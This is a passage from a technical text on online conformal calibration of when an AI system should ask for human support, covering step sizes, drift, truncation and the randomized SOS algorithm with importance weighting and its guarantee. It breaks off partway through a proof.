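Most runs should have a much smaller gap than the general bound allows. Gibbs and Candès also analyze a simplified case without noise, where the gap is roughly the distance between the starting value and the ideal one, divided by $T\gamma$. A start that is off by 0.05 would then give a gap of about 0.01 after 1,000 rounds. They argue that the general bound is still close to the best possible, because nobody can know beforehand how far off the starting value is.

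Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, using a standard forecasting model that they refitted each day to the previous 1,250 trading days. They examined twelve stocks and plotted the four on which a fixed error level had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over two-year windows stayed about as close to 90% as it would if errors occurred independently with a 10% chance each day. They report that the method also performed well on the other eight stocks.

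Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, moved the threshold on the score without first converting it to an error level. They called this quantile tracking and showed that adaptive conformal inference is a special case. For missed support, the threshold follows the $\alpha$-quantile of the scores on beneficial rounds. With a 20% target, this is the value that 20% of those scores fall below.

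Their tests on Amazon's share price also show that a method can meet its target without being useful. With a large step size, adaptive conformal inference kept coverage close to 90% by frequently returning infinite ranges. Quantile tracking is still in use. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several controllers that each contain it.

### Errors of different sizes

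Errors can also be graded by severity. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) replaces $\text{err}_t$ with any bounded loss $\ell_t$ and keeps the rest of the update. An operator who rates harm from 0 to 1 can therefore use the ratings directly as the loss. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.1, a solo action with a harm rating of 0.3 lowers the threshold by 0.025, and one with a rating of 1 lowers it by 0.095.

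The main example estimates distances in road images. For every pixel, the model gives a range that should contain the true distance, and the loss is the share of pixels whose range misses it. With a target loss of 20%, the ranges covered an average of 80.00% of pixels over 2,000 test frames. The ranges were 18 metres wide on average, and the guarantee does not ensure that a driver could use them.

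The average hid the fact that in 17% of frames, the ranges covered no more than 60% of the pixels in the centre of the image, where errors may matter most. Feldman and colleagues added a second parameter with its own update to keep such frames to 10%, and used whichever parameter gave wider ranges. The share of these frames fell to 9.9%, while overall coverage rose to about 85.6%, above the first target of 80%.

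The proof again shows that the parameter stays within a range and cancels the intermediate terms. It requires the loss to be always below the target at the most cautious setting and always above it at the least cautious. These conditions make the parameter reverse direction at each end of its range.

The missed-support rule meets both conditions, because on a beneficial round asking always gives a loss of 0 and acting alone always gives a loss of 1. A limit on harmful solo actions per round meets only the first condition. Asking still gives a loss of 0, but acting alone usually does too, because most solo actions do no harm.

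### Capping the threshold when errors are rare

To limit harmful solo actions per round, the rule updates the threshold every round using $\ell_t=(1-a_t)\,e_t$. It needs less feedback than the missed-support rule because $\ell_t$ is 0 in every round with support, so the operator only has to find out whether each solo action was harmful.

Suppose the target is 5% but the system would cause harm on only 1% of rounds even if it never asked. The threshold keeps rising. With a step size of 0.1 and a start of 0.5, it reaches 4.5 after 1,000 rounds if the system acts alone throughout. If the cases then become much harder, the system has to make 37 harmful decisions in a row before the threshold drops below 1 and it can ask about anything. Few operators would want this, but the long-run average permits it because the system made only 10 of the 50 errors allowed in the first 1,000 rounds.

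The remedy is to stop the threshold at 1:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\min\{1,\ \lambda_t-\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)\}.$$

The cap can only make the new threshold lower than it would otherwise have been, so on every round

$$\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)\le\lambda_t-\lambda_{t+1}.$$

Adding this up over $T$ rounds cancels the intermediate thresholds as before. The last threshold is still at least $-\eta(1-\alpha)$, because it drops only after a harmful solo action. Therefore

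$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t\le\alpha+\frac{\lambda_1+\eta(1-\alpha)}{\eta T}.$$

The cap removes the guarantee's lower bound on the error rate, so the rate may stay well below the target. This is not a problem when the rate is low because the system makes few errors. In the example, the first harmful action after the change would lower the threshold from 1 to 0.905, and the system would immediately start asking about the highest-scoring cases.

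In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) prove a similar one-sided bound for decisions in general. Their proof requires only that some safe setting keeps the average loss at or below the target once it has had time to work. A robot moving through a crowd may need $K$ steps to steer clear of people, which adds $K/T$ to the bound. Asking for support prevents a wrong solo action immediately, so here $K$ is 1.

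A similar limit at the bottom of the range would break the guarantee. Suppose an operator resets negative thresholds to 0, every beneficial case has a score of 0, the target is 20%, and the step size is 0.1. Under the missed-support rule, the system asks when the threshold is 0, and the threshold rises to 0.02. The system then misses the next beneficial case, and the threshold should drop to −0.06 but is reset to 0. The system therefore misses every second beneficial case, a rate of 50%. Without the reset, it would have to ask on four beneficial rounds before it could miss another, which gives the intended 20%. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani warn of the same problem in forecasting, where practitioners may be tempted to rule out infinite ranges.

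This kind of update suits the selective error rate less well. The threshold would move only on rounds that the system handles alone. The proof still gives an upper bound, but if a few errors push the threshold to 0 or below, the system asks every time from then on, and the threshold never moves again.

### What the score is for

The proof uses only the facts that the score lies between 0 and 1 and that the system asks when the score is at or above the threshold. The score doesn't have to predict anything. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, state their theorem for an arbitrary sequence of scoring functions, so an operator can also replace the scoring model during the run without losing the guarantee.

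A bad score makes the system ask more often. Take a long run in which support would help on 20% of rounds, spread evenly, with a missed-support target of 20%. Consider three scores, each after the threshold has settled:

- If beneficial cases score 0.9 and all others 0.1, the threshold hovers around 0.9. The system asks about four-fifths of the beneficial cases and none of the others, a support rate of 16%.
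- If every case scores 0.5, the threshold hovers around 0.5 and the system alternates between asking about everything and asking about nothing. Its support rate is about 80%, the same as a coin flip would need.
- If beneficial cases score 0.1 and all others 0.9, the threshold hovers around 0.1. The system asks about all the useless cases and four-fifths of the beneficial ones, a support rate of 96%.

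The missed-support rate is about 20% in all three, so only the support rate tells them apart.

The score also affects how evenly the errors are spread over time. In the stock test, Gibbs and Candès divided each forecast error by the predicted volatility, so that calm and turbulent periods gave similar scores. When they left out the division, coverage over two-year windows swung much further from 90%, although the long-run guarantee still applied. They note that a larger step size can partly make up for this.

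## Choosing how fast the threshold moves

The proof for the threshold update works with any positive step size $\eta$, but the choice matters a lot in practice. With a large step, the threshold adapts quickly when the cases change and the average soon reaches its target, but the threshold keeps swinging even when nothing has changed. A small step keeps the threshold steady but makes it slow to react.

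### One sudden shift

Suppose the missed-support target is 20% and the scores of beneficial cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the ideal threshold is 0.20. Partway through the run, the scoring model starts to score these cases too low, and their scores are now spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. A threshold of 0.20 would miss 40% of them, so the ideal threshold falls to 0.10. The table compares two step sizes on this invented stream, counting only beneficial rounds.

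| | Step size 0.05 | Step size 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical swing in the chance of a miss before the shift | 6 points | 2 points |
| Rounds until the expected missed-support rate is back to 21% | 29 | 299 |
| Extra misses because of the shift | 2 | 20 |
| Largest gap from the target that the proof allows after 1,000 rounds | 2.1 points | 20.1 points |

The number of extra misses follows from the sum in the proof. The threshold falls by 0.10 only after $0.10/\eta$ misses beyond the budget, whatever the order of events. An operator can therefore estimate in advance how many extra misses a shift would cause by dividing the distance the threshold would have to move by the step size.

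The swing grows more slowly than the step size. Each outcome moves the threshold by an amount proportional to $\eta$, but the pull back towards the ideal value is also proportional to $\eta$, and together these effects make the swing proportional to $\sqrt\eta$. In this example its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.08\,\eta}$, so a step ten times as large produces a swing about three times as large.

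Swings in the threshold also waste calls. In the earlier example with four types of case, a steady threshold of 0.4 met a 20% target with 300 calls per 1,000 cases. A threshold that was 0.8 for 27% of the time and 0.1 for the rest would miss the same share of beneficial cases but need about 464 calls.

### Constant steps

A constant step suits a stream that may change at any time. Gibbs and Candès derived an error bound that is smallest when the step size is proportional to the square root of how far the ideal level moves per round, so four times as much drift calls for a step twice as large. Since the drift isn't known beforehand, they chose 0.005 because it gave fairly steady levels and still followed the shifts in their data. With too small a step, the method behaved much like one that never adapts.

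*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), which labels cell types online with some help from experts, also uses constant steps. It treats their size as an empirical question and tests values from a tenth to ten times the default.

### Steps that shrink

If the cases come from a stable population, the threshold never settles under a constant step size. In their work on decaying step sizes, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with independent draws and a fixed scoring function, the threshold visits both extremes infinitely often. The system asks about every case at one extreme and about none at the other. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, and it can be very rare. With a step size of 0.05, the threshold in the example would need at least 80 useful calls, with almost no misses among them, to climb from 0.20 to 1, and a real run is unlikely to contain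 such a streak.

Their remedy is to shrink the step as the run goes on:

$$\eta_t=\eta_1\,t^{-1/2-\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1/2. The steps shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so the threshold can always travel as far as it needs to. They also shrink fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so the random jolts die out. On independent draws, the threshold converges to the ideal value if there is only one. On an arbitrary sequence, the gap between the average error and the target after $T$ rounds is still at most

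$$\frac{1+\eta_1}{\eta_T\,T}.$$

This guarantee is looser because a late miss hardly moves the threshold, which allows many misses before the threshold reaches the bottom of its range. With $\eta_1=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for a constant step of 0.05.

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared these two schedules on hourly electricity demand in New South Wales and on shuffled photographs from the ImageNet collection. Both soon reached 90% coverage on average, but the chance of covering the next outcome was much steadier with the decaying step. Coverage averaged over 1,000 rounds, however, stayed closer to 90% with the constant step, because after a few misses in a row that step makes the next range so wide that it cannot miss. An operator who looks only at weekly error rates would therefore pick the less stable method.

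The decaying step does badly when a shift comes late. If the shift in the invented stream came after 100,000 beneficial rounds, the step would have shrunk to 0.001, and the system would make about 100 extra misses. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* describes decaying steps as a reasonable choice for stability, but not always the better one.

One remedy is to enlarge the step again after a suspected shift. The long-run guarantee still holds if these resets are rare enough and the step does not decay too quickly. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a version that resets after ten misses or thirty successes in a row. On about 3,000 forecasting series, it returned infinite ranges on 0.5% of rounds, compared with 0.7% for plain decay and 1.1% for a constant step, but its coverage fell to 88.5%.

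These triggers are crude. At a 10% error rate, any thirty rounds have a 4% chance of containing no error, so false alarms will be common. If a shift raised the error rate to 40% and the threshold didn't move, ten errors in a row would take about 16,000 rounds on average to appear.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use a more careful test and drop the step size. They set the threshold from a block of recent cases, hold it fixed for the next block, and make each block three times as long as the last. After every round, they compare the error count with its target over every stretch of the current block that ends at that round. If the count for any stretch is too far from the target to be chance, they go back to short blocks. They check many stretches because too many errors in one period and too few in the next can cancel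 out.

Suppose the data are independent and their distribution changes abruptly $N$ times in $T$ rounds. The distances between the error probability and its target then sum to order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Liang and colleagues prove that no threshold method can improve on this order in the worst case. Up to a constant, three changes in 10,000 rounds give a total of around 200, an average of 2 percentage points per round. However, the method has no guarantee for arbitrary sequences.

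### Several step sizes at once

Another approach is to run several step sizes side by side and give more weight to those that have done well lately. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, propose this for forecasting, and it carries over to missed support directly. Keep $K$ thresholds $\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K$ with step sizes $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ and weights $w^1,\dots,w^K$ that start out equal. The system acts on the weighted average of the thresholds. After each beneficial round with score $s$:

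1. Each threshold receives a loss for its distance from the score:
$$\ell^i=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(s-\lambda^i) & \text{if } s\ge\lambda^i,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(\lambda^i-s) & \text{if } s<\lambda^i.\end{cases}$$
2. Its weight shrinks according to that loss, and a small share $\sigma$ of the total weight is then divided equally among all $K$:
$$\bar w^i=w^i e^{-\rho\,\ell^i},\qquad w^i_{\text{new}}=(1-\sigma)\,\bar w^i+\frac{\sigma}{K}\sum_j\bar w^j.$$
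3. Each threshold moves by the usual update with its own step size, as if the system had followed it alone.

One outcome is enough to update all the thresholds, because the score shows what each would have done. The loss is the pinball loss, whose average is lowest at the $\alpha$-quantile of the scores, where the threshold should be. Gibbs and Candès use eight step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.128. For a 20% target, their formulas give $\rho\approx1.55$ and $\sigma=0.001$. A threshold 0.1 above the score then loses 12% of its weight, and one 0.1 below loses 3%. The shared portion keeps every weight above zero, so a large step size that did badly in a calm period can regain weight soon after a shift.

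In their simulation, the jumps in the data were small, then large, then small again. The parallel method enlarged its step when the jumps grew and reduced it afterwards. A rival method that weighted all past rounds equally was slow to enlarge its step and never reduced it. On stable data, the parallel method did slightly worse than the rival. Its results were also less favorable in a test on 3,000 series by Angelopoulos and colleagues, where it returned infinite ranges on 3.7% of rounds, more than three times as often as a constant step.

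The parallel method also loses part of the long-run guarantee. Each threshold would meet the target if the system followed it alone, but a changing blend of them may not. Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error converges to the target if $\rho$ and $\sigma$ shrink to zero, but shrinking them also makes the method less responsive. They recommend keeping both constant and accepting a small bias. They found that this bias matters little in practice, though it may matter to an operator who has promised a particular error rate.

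### Recomputing old errors

Some of the delay after a shift comes from outdated forecast errors rather than the step size. Adaptive conformal inference relies on past errors, and after a shift, those errors come from a model that had not yet been trained on data from the new conditions. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) recomputes all the errors in a recent window whenever a new outcome arrives. The recomputed error for case $i$ is the one the current model would have made had it been trained on every other case in the window.

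Refitting the model once per case would be slow, but for some models a shortcut gives the same answer:

$$\text{recomputed error}_i=\frac{y_i-\hat f(x_i)}{1-S_{ii}}.$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model fitted to the whole window, and $S_{ii}$ measures how strongly outcome $i$ influences its own prediction. This influence makes the case look easier to predict than it is, and the division corrects for that.

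In a simulation with an abrupt change after 250 rounds and a 90% target, the ranges with recomputed errors covered 90.5% of outcomes, with an average width of 2.89. The same regression model without recomputation covered 95.5% with an average width of 4.13, so its ranges were wider than necessary. Recomputing the errors doesn't change how the error level is updated, so the long-run guarantee still holds.

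The shortcut works for kernel ridge regression and similar models, whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, but not for a large language model's own estimate of whether it needs help. An operator might still use it for a small regression model that turns such estimates into scores. The results depend heavily on the window length, which Jun and Ohn set by hand.

### What a tight average costs

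Every schedule so far trades a steady threshold against a tight average. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, determine how much of this trade-off any method must accept. Let $E_T$ be the number of errors in $T$ rounds minus the budget $\alpha T$. They require that on every sequence and for every $T$,

$$\frac{|E_T|}{T}\le\kappa\,T^{-\beta},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The total may therefore stray from the budget by at most $\kappa T^{1-\beta}$ errors. A larger $\beta$ is stricter, and at $\beta=1$ the allowance stays constant however long the run. For missed support, $T$ counts the beneficial rounds.

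They then ask how such a method performs when the data happen to be independent draws from one distribution. The comparison is with an ideal rule that knows the distribution and has an error probability of exactly $\alpha$ on every round. A departure is a round on which either the method or the ideal rule makes an error but not both. For scores with a continuous distribution, the smallest expected number of departures that a method can guarantee is of order

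$$T^{\max(1/2,\;\beta)}.$$

The requirement does not change the order for $\beta$ up to $1/2$. Above that, the exponent rises with $\beta$, a change that Gui and colleagues call a phase transition.

Part of the loss comes from having to learn the threshold. An estimate from $t$ past cases is typically off by about $1/\sqrt t$, and these errors add up to about $\sqrt T$ over a run of $T$ cases, with or without a limit on the average.

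The rest of the performance loss arises because even an ideal rule's error count varies by chance. Its errors behave like tosses of a biased coin, so the total strays from the budget by about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)T}$. With a 20% target and 10,000 beneficial rounds, an ideal system would miss 2,000 cases, give or take 40. A method that must stay within 10 misses of the budget therefore has to depart from the ideal rule repeatedly.

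We can count these forced departures by dividing the run into blocks just long enough for the ideal rule's total to stray by about twice the width of the allowance. The allowance is of order $T^{1-\beta}$, and a total strays by about the square root of the number of rounds, so each block has about $T^{2-2\beta}$ rounds. The method must make about $T^{1-\beta}$ departures in each block to stay within its limits, and there are about $T^{2\beta-1}$ blocks, for a total of about $T^{\beta}$ departures.

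### Intervening only at the limit

A simple method attains the best possible order. It takes its threshold from past scores, as split conformal prediction does, and overrides it only when the next outcome could break the limit. Applied to missed support, with $N$ beneficial rounds so far, the rule would be:

- If one more miss would take the total above $\kappa(N+1)^{1-\beta}$, ask for support.
- If one more useful call would take the total below $-\kappa(N+1)^{1-\beta}$, act alone.
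- Otherwise, compare the score with the $\alpha$-quantile of past scores on beneficial rounds.

Gui and colleagues call this truncation. When $\beta$ is below 1/2, the allowance grows faster than the deviation in an ideal rule's total, so the expected number of overrides that rule would need stays bounded however long the run.

The standard update performs worse because it moves the threshold after every outcome. To meet the same requirement, it uses steps proportional to $t^{-(1-\beta)}$. The threshold swings by about the square root of the step size, and these swings add up to order $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$ if the scores are neither too concentrated nor too sparse anywhere in their range. The table shows the orders for 10,000 rounds with all constants set to 1.

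| $\beta$ | Allowed distance from the budget | Departures with truncation | Departures with the standard update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 250 | 100 | 630 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 630 | 2,500 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 4,000 | 6,300 |

In simulations of 250,000 rounds, Gui and colleagues started the standard update at the ideal threshold. The update still accumulated departures faster than truncation at all three values of $\beta$ they compared.

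Few operators would want a system that refuses useful help because it has made too few mistakes. Gui and colleagues also treat separate limits above and below the budget, and the looser limit determines the order of the cost. Without a lower limit, the cost is of order $\sqrt T$ even if the upper limit is a constant number of misses, because the total can still fall well below the budget, and while it is there the method has nothing to correct. Strictly capping excess misses therefore has a much lower cost than keeping the rate close to the target from both sides.

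### When nobody knows whether the cases drift

Truncation is the best choice for stable data, but it can respond poorly to drift. Suppose the invented stream shifts after 10,000 beneficial rounds, with $\beta=1/2$ and $\kappa=1/2$. If the total is on budget at that moment, the system can make 50 extra misses before the rule intervenes, which takes about 250 beneficial rounds. The threshold barely changes because it relies on all past scores. Even 10,000 beneficial rounds later, it would be 0.133, which misses 27% of beneficial cases unless the override applies. Without a lower limit, the system could also have accumulated unused misses, which it would use up first. Gui and colleagues leave open how to combine their guarantee with good performance under drift.

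An operator who doesn't know whether the inputs drift should probably accept some swing. A constant swing does the same harm each round, but if the step keeps shrinking, a shift does more harm the later it comes. A reasonable compromise is to shrink the step at first and then hold it at a minimum. The bound for decaying steps still applies because it requires only that the step never increases. With a first step of 0.05 and a minimum of 0.005, the missed-support rate is within 2.1 percentage points of its target after 10,000 beneficial rounds.

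The worst shift worth planning for can set the minimum step size. If the ideal threshold might fall by 0.1 and the operator can tolerate 20 extra misses, the step should be at least $0.1/20=0.005$. Plotting the threshold over time also helps, because the average error can be on target even when the threshold is unstable. Swings around a steady level suggest that the step is too large, while a long slide in one direction suggests drift and may call for a larger step.

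All of this assumes full feedback. A system that sees the benefit of asking only after it asks cannot keep the exact count of misses that truncation needs. It can estimate that count by asking at random, but this makes the threshold's jumps larger.

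## Asking at random when benefit is seen only after asking

Full feedback is rare. The diagnostic assistant usually sees the benefit of the tests only when it orders them. The missed-support update lowers the threshold only after a miss, but misses happen when the assistant acts alone, so it usually cannot observe them.

### A threshold that can only rise

This example uses the same ten patients and scores as the full-feedback example, with the same 20% target, step size of 0.1 and starting threshold of 0.50. This time the assistant updates the threshold only after it has asked.

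| Round | Score | Would tests help? | Threshold with full feedback | Threshold with partial feedback | Action with partial feedback | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | Ask | Useful call |
| 2 | 0.30 | No | 0.52 | 0.52 | Alone | None |
| 3 | 0.51 | Yes | 0.52 | 0.52 | Alone | None |
| 4 | 0.47 | No | 0.44 | 0.52 | Alone | None |
| 5 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.44 | 0.52 | Alone | None |
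| 6 | 0.20 | No | 0.46 | 0.52 | Alone | None |
| 7 | 0.71 | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | Ask | Useful call |
| 8 | 0.35 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.54 | Alone | None |
| 9 | 0.55 | No | 0.40 | 0.54 | Ask | Needless call |
| 10 | 0.42 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.54 | Alone | None |

The assistant now misses four of the six patients whom the tests would have helped, compared with two under full feedback. Its log contains three calls, two of them useful, but none of the misses. Every useful call raises the threshold by 0.02, and nothing lowers it.

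Suppose that in a longer run every beneficial case scores 0.6, the target is 10%, the step size is 0.05 and the threshold again starts at 0.50. Each useful call raises the threshold by 0.005, so after 21 of them it is 0.605 and the system never asks about such a case again. If the run contains 1,000 beneficial cases, the system misses 979 of them. An operator who reads the log finds 21 calls about these cases, all useful, and could easily conclude that the system asks at the right moments.

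*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a system that accepts or rejects a model's answers and can call a reliable checker in uncertain cases. If nearly every answer scores above the acceptance threshold, the system rarely calls the checker and so cannot detect that its error rate is too high.

A cleverer deterministic rule would fail too. If every call reveals that support was useless, anyone who knows the rule and the inputs can work out beforehand which rounds it will act alone on. Now suppose support would help on exactly those rounds. Every call then does reveal that support was useless, so the rule acts alone whenever support would help, and its missed-support rate is 100%. A deterministic rule can avoid this only by asking every time. The argument also covers a fixed schedule of checks, such as asking on every tenth round.

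Deterministic methods can succeed if the cases follow a pattern. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, study a learner that sees the correct label only when it predicts 1, as a spam filter gets corrections only for messages it lets through to the inbox. They give the first widely applicable deterministic method for this problem. It requires some rule from a suitable class to fit the labels reasonably well, and even then it can do much worse than a randomized method. If the best rule makes about $\sqrt T$ mistakes in $T$ rounds, a randomized learner can keep its mistakes to roughly that order, but on the harder classes a deterministic learner makes on the order of $T^{3/4}$. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 mistakes compared with 1,000.

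Some kinds of partial feedback give more information than this one. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) considers forecasts that are sets of possible labels, without assuming independent data as earlier work on partial feedback did. The forecaster sees the true label if the set contains it, and otherwise still learns that the set was wrong. A system that acts alone has no such signal, because a correct decision to act alone looks the same as a wrong one.

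### The SOS algorithm

The remedy is to ask occasionally about randomly chosen cases that score below the threshold. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani and colleagues call their version Strategic Oversight for Support-seeking (SOS). Each round has five steps.

1. The system drafts an output and computes its score $s_t$.
2. It sets the probability of asking, $p_t$. This is 1 if the score is at or above the threshold $\lambda_t$, and $\mu$ if the score is below it.
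3. It tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability $p_t$, and asks for support on heads.
4. On tails, it acts alone and leaves the threshold where it is.
5. On heads, it gets support, observes the benefit indicator $g_t$ and updates the threshold:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\frac{\eta\,g_t}{p_t}\,x_t,\qquad x_t=(1-p_t)\,b_t-\alpha.$$

Here $b_t$ is 1 if the score is below the threshold and 0 otherwise.

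One more line of the algorithm can retrain the score after each call, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

A call that reveals no benefit leaves the threshold unchanged, so only useful calls matter. With a 10% target, an exploration rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05, they have these effects:

| Score of the beneficial case | Probability of asking | Change in the threshold if the system asks | Average change per beneficial case |
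|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the threshold | 100% | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| Below the threshold | 10% | −0.40 | −0.04 |

Above the threshold, $p_t$ is 1, $b_t$ is 0 and the change is $0.05\times0.1=0.005$. Below it, the change is

$$-0.05\times\frac{0.9-0.1}{0.1}=-0.40.$$

One benefit discovered by exploring therefore undoes 80 ordinary useful calls. A drop of 0.40 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and for a while afterwards the system will ask about many cases that don't need it. A smaller step size shrinks the drop in proportion but also slows adjustment.

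A random call also provides support, so if it reveals a benefit, the patient gets the corrected diagnosis and the round does not count as a miss.

### Why the update divides by the probability

Exploration finds only one in ten of the beneficial cases below the threshold. Each find therefore has to stand for ten cases, nine of which went by unseen. This is importance weighting. If $z$ is the quantity of interest and the system observes it with probability $p$, it records $z/p$ when it does and 0 when it doesn't. The average record is

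$$p\cdot\frac{z}{p}+(1-p)\cdot 0=z,$$

so the records are right on average for every single case, whatever order the cases come in. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) uses the same device to train a classifier that pays for each label. It requests a label with a probability that depends on the example and the history so far, and gives the labelled example a weight of one over that probability.

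Random asking does not work without the weights. If the update left out the division by $p_t$, a find would lower the threshold by 0.04 instead of 0.40. Let $q$ be the share of beneficial cases that score below the threshold. The average upward and downward movements would balance when

$$q\times0.1\times0.04=(1-q)\times0.005,$$

which gives $q\approx56\%$. Since exploration rescues a tenth of those cases, the missed-support rate would settle at 50%, five times the target.

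*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how misleading an unweighted method can be in a related problem. The system forecasts a range for the outcome of each available action, then takes one action and sees only that outcome. In a simulation with five actions and a 90% target, adaptive conformal inference covered 90.0% of logged outcomes. But for the worst-affected action, the share of rounds on which the range would have contained the outcome was 23 percentage points off target. In another run, where the probability of taking an action could be as low as 0.1%, coverage for the worst-affected action was only about 42%.

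Weighting by one over the probability of the action reduced the 23-point gap to 2.5 points. Coverage in the log then rose to 96.9%, which looks needlessly cautious. Coverage in the log was misleading for both methods, because the chosen actions were not typical of all actions.

The correction requires the true probabilities. When Qiao and colleagues ran their method as if all actions were equally likely, although they weren't, the gap in a similar simulation was 25 points, the same as without weights. A variant that also uses a model to predict the unseen errors, and applies the weights only to the model's mistakes, stayed within 3 points. This requirement is easier to meet in SOS, which makes the random choice itself, so $\mu$ is known exactly. But if an engineer adds a second filter that silently cancels some of the random calls, the true probability is lower than $\mu$ and the weights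 are too small.

### The resting point

The factor $1-p_t$ accounts for the beneficial cases below the threshold in which the system asks anyway because it is exploring. Under full feedback, every beneficial case below the threshold is a miss, but in SOS such a case is a miss only with probability $1-\mu$, and the update counts that probability rather than a whole miss.

The factor determines where the threshold settles. Let $q$ again be the share of beneficial cases that score below the threshold. Thanks to the weights, the average change per beneficial case is

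$$-\eta\big[q(1-\mu-\alpha)-(1-q)\alpha\big]=-\eta\big[q(1-\mu)-\alpha\big].$$

This is zero when

$$q=\frac{\alpha}{1-\mu}.$$

If the target and the exploration rate are both 10%, 11.1% of the beneficial cases lie below the threshold. The system asks at random in a tenth of these and misses the rest, which make up the intended 10% of all beneficial cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* uses a similar update without this factor. At the same rates, 10% of the relevant cases would lie beyond the threshold and the system would get only 9% wrong, which is safe but takes more calls than the target requires.

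The stream that trapped the deterministic rule illustrates the resting point. Every beneficial case scores 0.6, and after 21 useful calls the threshold is at 0.605. The system now asks about a beneficial case only when a coin toss selects it, which takes ten beneficial cases on average, including nine misses. Discovering the benefit lowers the threshold to 0.205. The system then asks about the next 80 beneficial cases, and the threshold climbs back to 0.605. An average cycle has 90 beneficial cases. Ten of them (11.1%) arrive while the threshold is above 0.6, and the system misses nine of those (10% of the cycle).

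The wait varies a good deal. About 4% of cycles contain 30 or more misses in a row, which is the probability that 30 successive tosses all come up tails. The average is still correct over many cycles, but each patient in such a stretch has only a 10% chance of getting the tests.

The resting point also explains why Kiyani and colleagues require $\alpha<1-\mu$. If the target miss rate were 95% and the exploration rate 10%, random calls alone would limit misses to about 90% of beneficial cases. Even a find below the threshold would then raise the threshold, which would climb forever. Few operators would choose such a high target, so the condition rarely matters in practice.

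### The guarantee

Let $N$ be the number of rounds in a run of length $T$ on which support would have helped, and $M$ the number of those on which the system acted alone. Kiyani and colleagues assume a constant step size, a starting threshold between 0 and 1, and $\alpha<1-\mu$. Let $\delta$ be the failure probability that the operator accepts, and write $\ell=\log(4/\delta)$. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the coin tosses,

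$$\frac MN\le\alpha+\frac1N\Big(\frac1\eta+\frac2\mu\Big)+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{\mu N}}+\frac{4\ell}{3\mu N}.$$

The logarithms are natural, and the rate is defined as 0 if $N=0$. The first extra term comes from the threshold update and would remain, though smaller, under full feedback. The other two come from the coin tosses. The square-root term dominates in long runs and grows as exploration becomes rarer.

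The proof needs one tool beyond those used for full feedback. A martingale is a running total whose next step averages zero given everything that has happened so far, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Freedman's inequality limits how far such a total can stray. In the form given by Tropp (2011), in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, let $Y_k$ be the total after $k$ steps, $R$ a ceiling on any single step, and $W_k$ the sum of the variances of the steps, each calculated just before the step. Then for any $z\ge0$ and any fixed $\sigma^2>0$,

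$$\Pr\big(Y_k\ge z\text{ and }W_k\le\sigma^2\text{ for some }k\big)\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2/2}{\sigma^2+Rz/3}\right).$$

Setting the right side equal to a chosen failure probability $\delta'$ and solving for $z$ gives a more convenient version. Except with probability $\delta'$, the total stays below

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\log(1/\delta')}+\tfrac23R\log(1/\delta')$$

for as long as $W_k\le\sigma^2$.

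The proof has five steps, in which $a_t$ is again 1 if the system asks and 0 if it acts alone.

1. **The threshold stays in range.** It falls only when exploration finds a benefit below it. Scores are never negative, so it was above 0 at that moment. One drop is smaller than $\eta/\mu$, so the threshold never goes below $-\eta/\mu$. It started at 1 or lower, and its net fall over the run is therefore at most $1+\eta/\mu$.
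2. **The updates telescope.** Adding them up cancels every intermediate threshold and leaves
$$\sum_t g_t\frac{a_t}{p_t}x_t=\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta}\le\frac1\eta+\frac1\mu.$$
3. **A first martingale covers the unseen rounds.** The sum in step 2 contains only rounds on which the system asked. The same sum over all beneficial rounds, $\sum_t g_tx_t$, differs from it by
$$A=\sum_t g_tx_t\Big(1-\frac{a_t}{p_t}\Big).$$
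Each term averages zero before the toss, because $a_t$ equals $p_t$ on average. The full sum, $\sum_t g_tx_t$, equals $\bar M-\alpha N$, where $\bar M=\sum_t g_t(1-p_t)b_t$ adds up the probability of a miss on each beneficial round.
4. **A second martingale covers the luck of the tosses.** The actual number of misses differs from $\bar M$ by
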